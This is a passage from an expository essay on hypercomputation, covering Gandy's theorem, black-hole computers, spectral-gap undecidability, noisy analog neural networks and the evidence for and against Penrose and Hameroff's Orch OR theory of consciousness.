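Turing's 1936 analysis covered only clerks, who change one symbol at a time. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, extended it to machines whose parts all work at once. Copeland and Shagrir use the example of the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At each tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All the cells update together, and a pattern can grow without limit.

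Gandy considered machines that work in separate steps and involve no chance, and he set four conditions:

1. One can describe each state of the machine completely by a finite arrangement of parts, which may have parts of their own.
2. There is a fixed limit to how deeply parts can nest inside other parts.
3. The parts come from a fixed, finite stock of kinds, and anyone who knows how neighbouring parts overlap can work out the whole arrangement.
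4. What happens to each part at the next step depends only on its surroundings, up to a fixed size.

He proved that a machine satisfying these conditions computes only Turing-computable functions. Conditions 2 to 4 imply that there are only finitely many kinds of surroundings, so a finite table can list what happens in each. A program can then go through the machine part by part, look up each change and put together the next state. The program will be slower than the machine but will get the same result.

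Gandy also showed that if we weaken the conditions in almost any way, some machine that meets the weaker ones can compute any function on the whole numbers. Without the fourth condition, for example, surroundings could be of any size, so the table would be infinite, and an infinite table can contain the answer to every halting question.

Gandy thought real machines would meet the conditions because they have no arbitrarily small parts and no influence travels faster than light. In a world without atoms, the first assumption could fail. In 2001 the mathematician E. Brian Davies described how someone in a universe of continuous Newtonian matter could build a machine that makes a smaller and faster copy of itself, which makes another, and so on, so that together the machines finish infinitely many steps in a finite time. Terence Tao similarly planned to encode in the flow of a fluid a machine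 that replicates itself until the flow "blows up" in finite time, and in 2016 he did this for a modified version of the equations of fluid flow, according to the review *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024). Real fluids consist of molecules, so the copies could not keep shrinking.

Gandy's theorem does not cover all of physics. He deliberately left out analog devices, and most physical theories describe quantities that vary continuously.

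### Davis's objection

Martin Davis, who named the halting problem, thought that proposed hypercomputers could compute what Turing machines cannot only because uncomputable information had been built into them. *The Myth of Hypercomputation* mainly criticizes the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann's work on neural networks, in which each connection has a numerical strength. If the strengths are fractions, the networks compute exactly what Turing machines do. If they can be any real numbers, the networks can compute more, but only because someone has chosen strengths whose endless digits contain the answers. Davis added that no accepted physical theory lets us use infinitely many digits of a quantity. He was confident that the brain executes algorithms, and he thought the simplest hypothesis, though unproved, was that it does nothing else.

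The objection works against several of the devices in earlier sections, including the coin whose bias encodes the halting problem, but it would not apply to a proposal in which nothing uncomputable appears at the start. Such a proposal is therefore the best test of Davis's view. Ord complains that scientists have accepted the Turing limit on physics on very weak evidence, since the failure of clever people to design a hypercomputer shows only that designing one is hard. He compares hypercomputation to non-Euclidean geometry, which many mathematicians thought pointless until Einstein used it to describe space.

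### The wave equation

Physical laws relate continuous quantities, and such a law is usually called computable if a program can turn better and better approximations of the input into approximations of the output, to any desired accuracy. Addition is computable in this sense even if the two numbers are not, because knowing both numbers to seven decimal places is enough to work out their sum to six. According to Copeland and Shagrir, the known physical laws are mostly computable in this sense, with one well-known exception.

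The exception is the wave equation, which describes sound and light. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a wave in three dimensions whose starting shape is computable but whose later shape is not. The following simplified version shows how this can happen.

Suppose that the wave starts at rest and that its height depends only on the distance r from a central point. Call the starting height f(r). Waves from all directions converge on the centre, and if they travel one unit of distance per unit of time, the height there at time 1 is f(1) plus the slope of f at distance 1. Now build f as follows:

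1. Number all programs and run them side by side.
2. Whenever program n halts, after s steps, add the ripple sin(2ˢ(r − 1))/2ⁿ⁺ˢ to the starting shape. This ripple is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺ˢ high, but at distance 1 its slope is 1/2ⁿ.
3. To find f to within 1/2ᵏ, run the programs for k steps and ignore the rest, because the ripples from all programs that halt later add up to less than 1/2ᵏ. So f is computable.
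4. Every ripple has height zero at distance 1, so f(1) is zero. The slope there is the sum of 1/2ⁿ for all the programs that halt.

At time 1, the height at the centre therefore equals the bias of the coin that can be used to answer halting questions. No program can calculate this height, although a program can calculate the starting height at every point.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in a 2002 paper on whether wave computers could beat the Turing machine. They proved that a program can calculate the later heights of a wave from approximations of its starting heights and slopes. Approximating the heights of the Pour-El–Richards wave reveals very little about its slopes, since a ripple a millionth of a unit high can be as steep as a staircase. Someone could therefore build the wave to within any given error in height and still get the slopes badly wrong, which would make the later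 height at the centre badly wrong too. To get the slopes right, the builder would already have to know which programs halt. Davis's objection therefore applies after all, because the uncomputable number was in the starting slopes.

The wave is also physically unrealistic. If the unit of distance is a metre, a program that halts after forty steps needs ripples narrower than an atom. Pitowsky remarked that nobody can expect such a complicated starting shape to arise naturally, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places. He still took the example to show that physical processes need not preserve computability. He was right that the wave equation alone does not guarantee that waves preserve it, at least if we describe them only by their heights, but we have no reason to think that any actual wave fails to do so.

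### A computer outside a black hole

Relativity suggests a hypercomputer made of ordinary computers. Clocks that move differently, or sit in different gravitational fields, can record different amounts of time. In a 1987 lecture, Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who wanted to know whether Fermat's last theorem, then still unproved, was true. The mathematician boards a satellite that accelerates so strongly that all of the Earth's future fits into a finite time on board. Meanwhile his students, and then their students, check one set of numbers after another and will contact him if they find a counterexample.

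No satellite could accelerate like this, but general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows spacetimes in which gravity has the same effect. Physicists call them Malament–Hogarth spacetimes. The best-known example contains a rotating black hole, which has an outer horizon and an inner one. In the standard mathematical description, a traveller who falls in reaches the inner horizon after a finite time on their own clock, and signals from the whole endless future of the outside universe can reach them before they cross it. István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest have used this to design a machine for the halting problem:

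1. A traveller writes down "never halts" and sets off for a large, slowly rotating black hole.
2. A computer on Earth starts simulating the program in question. It sends the traveller a signal if the program halts, and otherwise it carries on forever.
3. If the signal arrives, the traveller changes the answer to "halts".
4. By the time the traveller reaches the inner horizon, any signal has arrived, so the answer is correct.

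Németi thinks the traveller could survive, because the black hole's rotation counteracts the forces that would otherwise pull them apart. But the traveller could never bring the answer back to Earth, because Earth's entire future would already have passed.

The setup requires no infinitely precise measurement and no uncomputable input, so Davis's objection does not apply. Gandy's theorem does not apply either, because although each of the two computers may satisfy its conditions, the system as a whole has no last step before the traveller learns the answer. Whether the system counts as a computer is debatable. Copeland and Shagrir say that it does on several current accounts of physical computation, though not if computing means carrying out an algorithm in the traditional sense. On their view, the system would refute all three versions of the physical Church–Turing thesis if it were physically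 possible.

This setup faces serious physical obstacles, however. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that signals gain energy on their way in, by a factor that grows without limit the later they set out, so a late signal could kill the traveller. The computer could compensate by making later signals weaker. But it also gives off heat, and a contributor to the online discussion *Can somebody explain this to me?* argues that an endless computation would deliver an infinite amount of radiation in a finite time and destroy the spacetime that made it possible. The same would apply to starlight and other stray radiation.

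Memory is another problem. A computer with n binary digits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must halt or repeat itself within that many steps. Unlimited time is therefore useful only with unlimited memory, which would seem to require unlimited matter and energy. Németi and Gyula Dávid have proposed ways around this too, but the expansion of our universe appears to be speeding up, which would put all but a finite amount of matter out of reach. The black hole would also not last forever. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, one as heavy as the sun would evaporate after roughly 10⁶⁷ years unless someone kept adding matter to it.

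Many physicists suspect that such situations cannot arise in nature. Roughly, the strong cosmic censorship hypothesis is that in any realistic spacetime, the state of the world at one time determines everything that happens everywhere else. Malament–Hogarth spacetimes violate this. Penrose proposed the hypothesis, which is one of the main obstacles to this kind of hypercomputer, but he also argues that the brain depends on another kind.

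Even if the machine is impossible, it reveals a gap in the argument from computable laws to computable processes. Another contributor to the same discussion lists four assumptions that together rule out hypercomputers:

- the laws of physics are computable;
- they cover everything that happens;
- the state of the world at one time fixes the rest, as cosmic censorship requires;
- knowing that state to finite precision is enough to work out the rest to a given precision.

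If all four assumptions hold, a Turing machine could simulate any supposed hypercomputer and get the same answers, so it would not be a hypercomputer. The first assumption is not enough by itself, since the equations of general relativity are computable as far as anyone knows. Chalmers's argument about the brain also needs the other three, but only for a brain during a lifetime on Earth, where nobody doubts the third.

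### Quantum measurements and Kieu's algorithm

Quantum mechanics seems to offer a more direct route. It represents every measurable quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and textbooks often assume that any quantity an operator represents can be measured. In 1997 the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that, on this assumption, a measurement could reveal whether a given program halts. Consider a system with an endless series of distinguishable states, such as a box that can hold any number of photons (particles of light). Define a quantity that has the value 1 when the box contains n photons and program n halts, and 0 when program n does not halt. An operator represents this quantity. Anyone who could measure it could put n photons in the box, make one measurement and learn whether program n halts. So either some operators represent quantities that nobody can measure, or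 the physical Church–Turing thesis is false.

The first option is easier to accept. The quantity is easy to define, but measuring it would require an apparatus that reacts correctly to every number of photons. An apparatus built from finitely many parts, with known forces and computable settings, would react in a computable way. Physicists already accept that not every operator corresponds to something they can measure. For example, they think no measurement can reveal a superposition of states with different total electric charges. Nielsen's argument shows that if the thesis is true, quantum theory needs another restriction of this sort, but it gives no reason to doubt that the restriction holds.

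Tien Kieu, who worked with Ord on biased coins, proposed a method that uses only operators with simple formulas. His method was for Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a way to tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no program can do this, and the problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Take the equation x² − 2y² − 7 = 0, which has the solution x = 3, y = 1. Kieu's method would work like this:

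1. Take two boxes of light and let the numbers of photons in them stand for x and y.
2. Design a system whose energy, when the boxes contain x and y photons, is (x² − 2y² − 7)². Its lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and more than zero if it does not.
3. Start with a simpler system in its state of lowest energy, and slowly change its forces into those of the designed system. According to the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system will very probably stay in its lowest state if the change is slow enough.
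4. Count the photons and put the numbers into the equation. If they do not solve it, nothing does.

In effect, the system searches infinitely many combinations at once. It is hard to know how slowly the experiment must run, because the required time differs from equation to equation. Kieu suggested that one could identify the lowest state by repeating the experiment more and more slowly until a single combination of numbers came up more than half of the time, and that this combination would be the right one.

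Kieu's rule cannot work for every equation. An ordinary computer can simulate each run of the experiment to any accuracy, because very large numbers of photons are so unlikely that it can ignore them. If the rule were correct, the computer could simulate slower and slower runs until one combination had a probability above one-half, and so solve Hilbert's tenth problem without any quantum system. No program can do that, so the rule must sometimes pick the wrong state. In 2006 Warren Smith published explicit counterexamples, in which a state other than the lowest has a probability of more than one-half. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, also raised a physical objection, that the forces would have to follow the formula exactly for unlimited numbers of photons, because the slightest error at high numbers could create a false lowest state.

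### The spectral gap

A quantum system's spectral gap is the energy it needs to move from its lowest energy level to the next. Small disturbances cannot excite a material with a gap, while in a gapless material the possible energies start immediately above the lowest one. The difference affects how a material behaves near absolute zero and how it changes from one phase to another. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can take a description of the forces between neighbouring particles in a two-dimensional grid and always determine whether the material has a gap.

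Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe a tiling puzzle that shows how a material can encode a computation. The tiles are squares with coloured edges, and each pair of neighbouring tiles whose touching edges differ in colour adds one unit of energy. The lowest energy is therefore zero if and only if the tiles can cover the region without a mismatch. One can choose the tiles so that, in a covering without mismatches, each row above the bottom one must show the tape of a Turing machine one step after the row below it. If we leave out the tiles for the halting state, the remaining tiles can cover an endless region without a mismatch only if the machine never halts. So no program can determine, for every starting row, whether the lowest energy stays at zero.

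The proof about the gap needs more steps, which Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, summarise:

1. Design the forces so that the system's lowest-energy state represents the entire history of a computation.
2. Make the energy depend on whether the computation halts. The difference is tiny, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square of the number of steps.
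3. Make the system run many copies of the computation next to one another, so that the tiny differences add up.
4. Combine this system with two others, one with a gap and one without, in such a way that the total energy determines which of them we observe.

This result contradicts the super-bold thesis if the model is physically possible, but it does not help anyone solve the halting problem. Any real sample is finite, and a computer can work out the energy levels of a finite sample, given enough time. A sample of a given size has room for only a limited number of steps of the computation. If its gap indicates that the program has not halted, we learn only that the program does not halt within that number of steps, which we could have found out by running it. Cubitt and his coauthors pointed out that the size at which a sample changes from gapless to gapped can be arbitrarily large and that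 no program can calculate it. It resembles the busy beaver numbers in this respect.

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues conclude that, in general, undecidability belongs to the mathematical model and not to the material. Any problem with finitely many cases is decidable, so an undecidable one must involve an infinity, such as infinitely many particles or infinite precision. They apply this to a 2024 model of a material that changes phase at an uncomputable value of some setting. That value is sharp only for an infinite material, so measuring it in a finite sample would not reveal uncomputable digits.

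The result about the gap matters because physicists often reason about infinite systems, which are simpler, and because it means that no general method can determine when a gap in small samples will persist in large ones. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the overstated objection that the result is meaningless because a computer can calculate the properties of any finite system.

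The result's physical relevance also depends on how delicate the model is. Bausch and colleagues extended it in 2020 to particles in a single line. In their model, markers divide the line into segments, each of which runs one copy of the computation. Each marker raises the energy by almost exactly as much as its segment lowers it, and the small net reduction determines where the markers go. For a segment of ten particles, this reduction is less than one part in 10³⁰⁸ of the basic interaction energy. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia proved that adding any fixed amount of energy to each marker, no matter how small, makes the problem decidable. Long segments then no longer lower the energy enough to offset their markers, and a program can find out whether there is a gap by checking lines up to a certain length. This proof covers one kind of disturbance in one model, and other models are undecidable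 across a whole range of settings. But no real material could have forces balanced to one part in 10³⁰⁸.

### Quantum gravity

Physicists do not yet have an agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so this is where one might still expect to find an uncomputable law. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to know already that the final theory cannot be purely computational. They argue as follows:

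1. A theory of quantum gravity must explain how space and time arise from something deeper, so one can treat it as a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which the facts about spacetime follow by rules.
2. The system must include arithmetic and be consistent, so by Gödel's theorem some true sentences in its language have no proof.
3. These sentences correspond to physical facts, perhaps the exact microscopic states of a black hole.
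4. To account for such facts, physics needs a non-algorithmic element, which they represent by adding to the theory a "truth predicate" that no program can generate.
5. A simulation is an algorithm and would lack this element, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

They cite the spectral gap and similar results as evidence that nature contains such an element, and they rely on Lucas and Penrose for the idea that people can grasp truths no algorithm can reach.

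The mistake is to infer from limits on what a theory can prove that the process it describes cannot be computed. The Game of Life, like a Turing machine, can be simulated exactly by a simple program, but no program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Any formal theory of the game therefore leaves some true statements about it unproved. The blog post *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* makes the same criticism. If the universe resembled the Game of Life in this respect, Gödel's theorem would apply to its physics, but a Turing machine could still simulate it.

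The other steps are also weak. In Gödel's proof, the unprovable sentences are statements about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues give no reason to think that such sentences describe black holes. The spectral gap is undecidable only for infinite materials, so no experiment has revealed a truth of the kind they need. *Computation Without a Simulator* objects that the universe could be a computation without being a simulation running on something else, so an argument against one is not automatically an argument against the other. Smith and Stocks (2026) reject the proposal in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*. Khan (2025), a former coauthor of Faizal's, considers the work important but asks for a clearer account of "non-algorithmic understanding" in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*.

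In 1986, Robert Geroch and James Hartle gave a better reason to think quantum gravity might be uncomputable. In one approach, physicists predict a quantity by adding up contributions from all the possible shapes of spacetime. They can approximate each shape by gluing together simple four-dimensional blocks, using more blocks for more accuracy. To avoid counting a shape twice, they have to know when two arrangements of blocks have the same overall form, and mathematicians have proved that no program can always tell. A prediction for a finite experiment could therefore be uncomputable, which is much more serious than an undecidable question about an infinite crystal.

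Geroch and Hartle thought physicists could accept such a theory, as mathematicians accept unsolvable problems, because people might find new methods for each further degree of accuracy. They admitted that the mathematics of their example was incomplete, and a correct theory might avoid the problem, for instance by allowing only some of the shapes or by counting them differently. If the correct theory did have this problem, the bold thesis could be false in the actual universe.

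## Whether a brain could use an uncomputable process

Even if quantum gravity or some other part of physics contained an uncomputable process, thought might still be computable, because the brain might have no way to use that process. To be useful, the process would have to respond to whatever the person was thinking about. Its results would then have to survive the heat and electrical noise of living tissue long enough to change which neurons fire. Most proposals for how a brain could use such a process rely either on quantities with infinitely many meaningful digits or on quantum states inside neurons.

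### Infinitely precise neural networks

Siegelmann developed her networks, which Davis criticised for having the answers built in, with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag in the early 1990s. Each idealised neuron holds a number between 0 and 1. At each time step, it multiplies the number of each neuron connected to it by the strength, or weight, of that connection, then adds the results and a constant. The total becomes its new number, with totals below 0 counted as 0 and totals above 1 as 1. Siegelmann and Sontag designed a universal network of this kind with 886 neurons, in which all the weights are fractions.

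A network of fixed size can do the work of an endless tape because one neuron can store a list of any length in the digits of its number. In the same way, a single weight w can hold the answer to every halting question. The network reads the answers one at a time:

1. Number all programs and write w in base 4, with 3 as its nth digit if program n halts and 1 if it does not. If programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and program 2 does not, w begins 0.3133 in base 4, which is about 0.87 in ordinary decimals.
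2. Calculate 4w − 2. If the first digit is 3, the total is at least 1, so the neuron's number becomes 1. If the first digit is 1, the total is below 0, so the number becomes 0.
3. Multiply w by 4 and subtract the first digit. This moves every digit one place to the left, so the answer for program 2 now comes first.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the answer for the right program comes up.

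With suitable weights, a network can compute any function on the whole numbers in this way. But each time step 3 runs, it multiplies any error in w by four. A weight accurate to one part in a thousand gives only about the first four answers, and the twentieth answer requires an accuracy of about one part in two trillion.

Siegelmann and Sontag argued that nobody needs to be able to measure a weight so precisely, because natural constants have their exact effects regardless. The planets, for example, respond to the exact strength of gravity. This is a fair answer to the complaint that we could never know the weight, but it doesn't explain how a brain would come to have the right one. A genome is a finite text, and natural selection can favour one digit over another only if the difference affects survival. Accidents of growth would determine all but the first few digits, and, like the length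 of Ord's mineral rod, those digits would not encode the answer to any question.

The Swiss mathematician Bruno Scarpellini described a related idea in 1963. An analog machine might produce a smooth curve and then measure directly whether the curve contains a given frequency. Scarpellini proved that, for some curves, no program can determine this for every frequency. For example, a curve could contain frequency n with strength 1/2ⁿ⁺ˢ if program n halts after s steps, and not contain it if program n never halts. A program can draw this curve as accurately as one likes, but anyone who knew exactly which frequencies it contained would know which programs halt. Forty years later, commenting on a translation of the paper, Scarpellini suggested that the brain might use analog processes like this for some of its decisions, perhaps in the axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals. The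 difficulty is again precision, because an instrument that can detect strengths down to one-millionth reveals only programs that halt within about twenty steps.

### What noise does to them

Real neurons are noisy, and the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass worked out what noise does to analog networks. In 1998, Maass and Pekka Orponen considered networks in which every neuron's number changes by a small random amount at each step. They made four main assumptions:

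- the number of neurons is fixed;
- the neurons' numbers stay within fixed limits;
- the noise spreads each number smoothly over a range of values;
- the network has to give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one-half by some fixed margin.

They proved that under these conditions even the slightest noise reduces the network to the level of a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can tell whether a row has an even number of 1s, as in Ord's example, because it only has to switch between two states. It cannot check whether a row of 1s of any length is as long as the row of 0s that follows it, which a Turing machine can do easily, because it would have to remember a count that has no upper limit.

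Noise makes the network behave in almost the same way in any two states that are close enough together. Because the neurons' values stay within limits, the possible states fall into a finite number of groups whose members are practically interchangeable. The weights may still have infinitely many digits, but the later digits no longer reliably affect the network's behaviour.

A year later, Maass and Sontag (a coauthor of the original theorem) studied noise that follows a bell curve, or any other noise that can occasionally push a neuron to any value in its range. A network with such noise cannot even reliably remember whether its first input symbol was a 1, because at every step the noise has some chance of erasing the memory. It can respond dependably only to a fixed number of its most recent inputs.

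This second result assumes that large errors sometimes happen. If the noise never exceeds a small limit, a network can still do whatever a finite automaton can, by pushing each value back towards 0 or 1 at every step, as digital circuits do. The 1998 result depends more on the fixed number of neurons. A noisy computer that can keep adding memory can correct its errors and do everything a Turing machine does. So the theorems show that infinitely precise weights give no advantage in a noisy network of fixed size. They do not show that brains are worse than computers, since every real computer also has limited memory. A growing network could recover more digits of a weight by averaging many noisy trials, but each further answer would take about sixteen times as many trials as the last, a steeper increase than for the coin whose bias encodes halting answers.

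Some supporters of an uncomputable brain also doubt that it would rely on continuous quantities. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, mention the possibility but object that neurons release their chemical signals in whole packets, so the chemistry of synapses cannot carry a continuous quantity. This objection is not conclusive, because the timing of the packets can vary continuously. But Maass and Orponen's theorem also covers networks that use the timing of impulses, so storing infinite digits in the timing would not help a brain.

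### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

Penrose's undiscovered law of collapse does not need infinitely precise quantities. Collapse is the change from a superposition, a combination of different states, to just one of those states, and Penrose thinks it is a real event that gravity causes. He said his argument did not depend on where in the brain collapse takes place. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed a place, and in the mid-1990s the two developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR ("reduction" is another word for collapse).

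Hameroff's candidates are microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. They consist of a protein called tubulin, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulin molecules. According to Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, conscious moments are the endings of quantum computations in these tubes. The theory works roughly like this:

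1. Many tubulins, in many neurons, enter a joint superposition of different states.
2. The states differ slightly in where their mass is. Mass curves spacetime, so the superposition includes two differently curved spacetimes. Penrose argues that nothing determines how to match up times in one with times in the other, and that the superposition is therefore unstable.
3. It lasts for a time of about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is a gravitational energy that measures how far apart the two arrangements of mass are. The more mass is involved, the sooner it collapses.
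4. If nothing outside disturbs the superposition before then, the collapse is a conscious moment. Its outcome influences which neurons fire, and no program could calculate it.

In the original version, collapse takes 25 milliseconds, to match a 40-cycle-per-second brain rhythm that accompanies consciousness. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, explains that Hameroff and Penrose take the mass to shift by about the width of a carbon nucleus. They calculated that about 20 billion tubulins would have to take part, or a million in each of 20,000 neurons. The gravitational energy E is then about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillion times less than the heat energy of a single molecule, so the tubulins would need extraordinary protection from their surroundings.

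Since 2014 the theory has also allowed much faster collapses. In their critical review *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a version in which a superposition of 10¹⁵ tubulins lasts only a ten-millionth of a second. Slower brain rhythms would arise from these collapses, just as two slightly mistuned notes produce a slow beat.

### How long quantum states last in the brain

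A superposition shows quantum behaviour only while nothing around it records which state it is in. If a water molecule bumps into an ion that is in two places at once, the molecule moves off differently depending on where the ion was, so it carries a record of the ion's position. From then on, the ion behaves as if it were in one place or the other by ordinary chance. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is why engineers cool and shield quantum computers. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) argues that large-scale quantum states in the brain are very implausible for this reason.

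In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how fast decoherence would happen in a neuron that was in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in the superposition all of them are both inside and outside. Collisions with other ions or with water molecules would destroy this state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even if only one ion crossed, the state would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, and thoughts take longer. Tegmark also calculated that if an electrical pulse were in two places along a microtubule, the nearest ion alone would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

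Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept Tegmark's estimate for whole neurons, which Orch OR does not require to be in superposition, but object that his microtubule calculation is about a different theory. In Orch OR the two states of a tubulin differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, whereas Tegmark's pulse is in a superposition of positions at least 24 nanometres apart, some ten million times farther. The three also treated tubulin as a molecule with separated positive and negative charges instead of one large charge, and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that a gel that forms around microtubules, together with ordered layers of water, could shield them and extend this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. The gel would liquefy between computations to let information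 in and out.

| Superposition | Estimated or required lifetime |
|---|---|
| A neuron both firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| A pulse in two places along a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ seconds |
| Tubulin shifted by the width of a nucleus, without shielding | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| The same with gel and ordered water around it | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds |
| Required for 40 collapses a second | 2.5 × 10⁻² seconds |
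| Required for the faster version of the theory | 10⁻⁷ seconds |

The reply is right that Tegmark analysed the wrong superposition, but its estimate has a serious gap because it uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin. If 20 billion tubulins share a state, the surroundings can disturb it through any one of them. In Tegmark's calculation for neurons, the lifetime shrinks in proportion to the number of ions involved, and a similar reduction here would bring 10⁻⁴ seconds down to less than 10⁻¹⁴. The faster version of the theory requires a shorter lifetime but far more tubulins. The theory therefore depends on the shielding, for which Hagan and colleagues offer a possible mechanism but no measurement.

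They also point out that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. But the formula treats the surrounding ions as freely moving particles, which is reasonable at body temperature and unreasonable near absolute zero, so the odd result at low temperatures is weak evidence against the estimate for a living brain. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives further recalculated lifetimes for microtubules of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on how the microtubule interacts with its surroundings. These figures vary so widely because little is known about which state to analyse.

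### Looking for collapse underground

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same formula for the lifetime of a superposition before Penrose and, unlike Penrose, also supplied an equation for how collapse unfolds. According to this equation, collapse is a random process that slightly jostles every particle all the time. Jostled charges give off radiation, so physicists can look for collapse without putting anything large into a superposition. The predicted amount of radiation depends on a length called R₀, which sets how sharply the theory locates a particle's mass. Halving R₀ makes the radiation eight times stronger.

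Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead reduces cosmic rays almost a millionfold. They shielded a germanium crystal with copper and lead. Over about 62 days they detected 576 photons in the chosen range of energies, while their simulation of ordinary radioactivity predicted 506. Penrose had suggested setting R₀ equal to the spread of an atomic nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the crystal. With that value, their formula predicts about 140,000 extra photons. They concluded that R₀ must be at least eleven times larger.

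*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes two later searches. The Majorana Demonstrator, a germanium detector, raised the minimum in 2022. XENONnT, a detector built to find dark matter, has since raised it to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eight times the Gran Sasso figure.

These limits cause trouble for Orch OR if it uses Diósi's equation. A larger R₀ spreads the mass out and makes the gravitational difference between the two states smaller, so more tubulins must take part for collapse to still happen in 25 milliseconds. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and others calculated that this would take 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, about four million times as many neurons as a human brain contains. According to a summary from the Wigner Research Centre for Physics in Budapest, where Diósi works, they did not rule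 out that a modified form of collapse might save the theory.

McQueen accepts that the measurements refute this variant but points out that neither Hameroff nor Penrose held it. In Penrose's view, collapse is instantaneous and acts backwards in time, so afterwards it is as if the particle had always been in one place. Nothing has jolted it, so it gives off no radiation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, agree that the experiments did not test the lifetime formula itself. Penrose's version has therefore survived, but only because he has not given an equation from which anyone could derive radiation or some other side effect.

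A direct test would put a heavy object into a superposition and see whether the superposition collapses within the predicted time. Penrose and his collaborators once proposed using a tiny mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within a few thousandths of a second. When Donadi and colleagues wrote, the heaviest molecules that physicists had sent along two paths at once were about a hundred billion times lighter than that mirror.

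### Anaesthetised rats and glowing microtubules

Hameroff thinks that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disturbing quantum states in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make animals harder to anaesthetise. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. In each session, they put a rat in a chamber with the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After several sessions, each rat was injected with epothilone B, a cancer drug that binds to microtubules and reaches the brain. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the ability to turn over (p = 0.0016).

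The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats could have built up tolerance to isoflurane. The researchers estimated that tolerance would add at most 40 seconds. Yet in four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated sessions. That group was on a different schedule, and some short-interval comparisons showed no tolerance, so this does not prove that the drug had no effect. A group receiving only dummy injections on the same schedule would have given a much clearer answer. When the researchers left out eight unusual sessions, the estimated effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds.

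A 2025 study found that other drugs acting on microtubules also change how sensitive mice are to isoflurane. Ma and Wang say that it broadly replicated the earlier rat result, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, treats it as dramatic confirmation. The two studies make it fairly plausible that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. But neurons use microtubules to transport materials to their synapses, so a drug could affect anaesthesia by changing this transport. Khan and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with theories of consciousness that involve no quantum effects.

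Other researchers have studied microtubules with ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and then either glows or passes the energy to another tryptophan nearby. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, farther than the usual model of random hops between molecules could easily explain. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that large networks of microtubules glow more efficiently than their separate parts. They interpreted this as superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together.

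These are good reasons to think that microtubules have interesting quantum properties. However, on average the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin molecule, which is about 8 nanometres, and the states lasted only around a hundred-millionth of a second. The experiments tracked energy moving between electrons and did not measure how far mass moves, which Penrose's theory depends on. Ma and Wang add that most of the evidence comes from preparations outside the living brain.

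### Quantum brains, real collapse and uncomputable collapse

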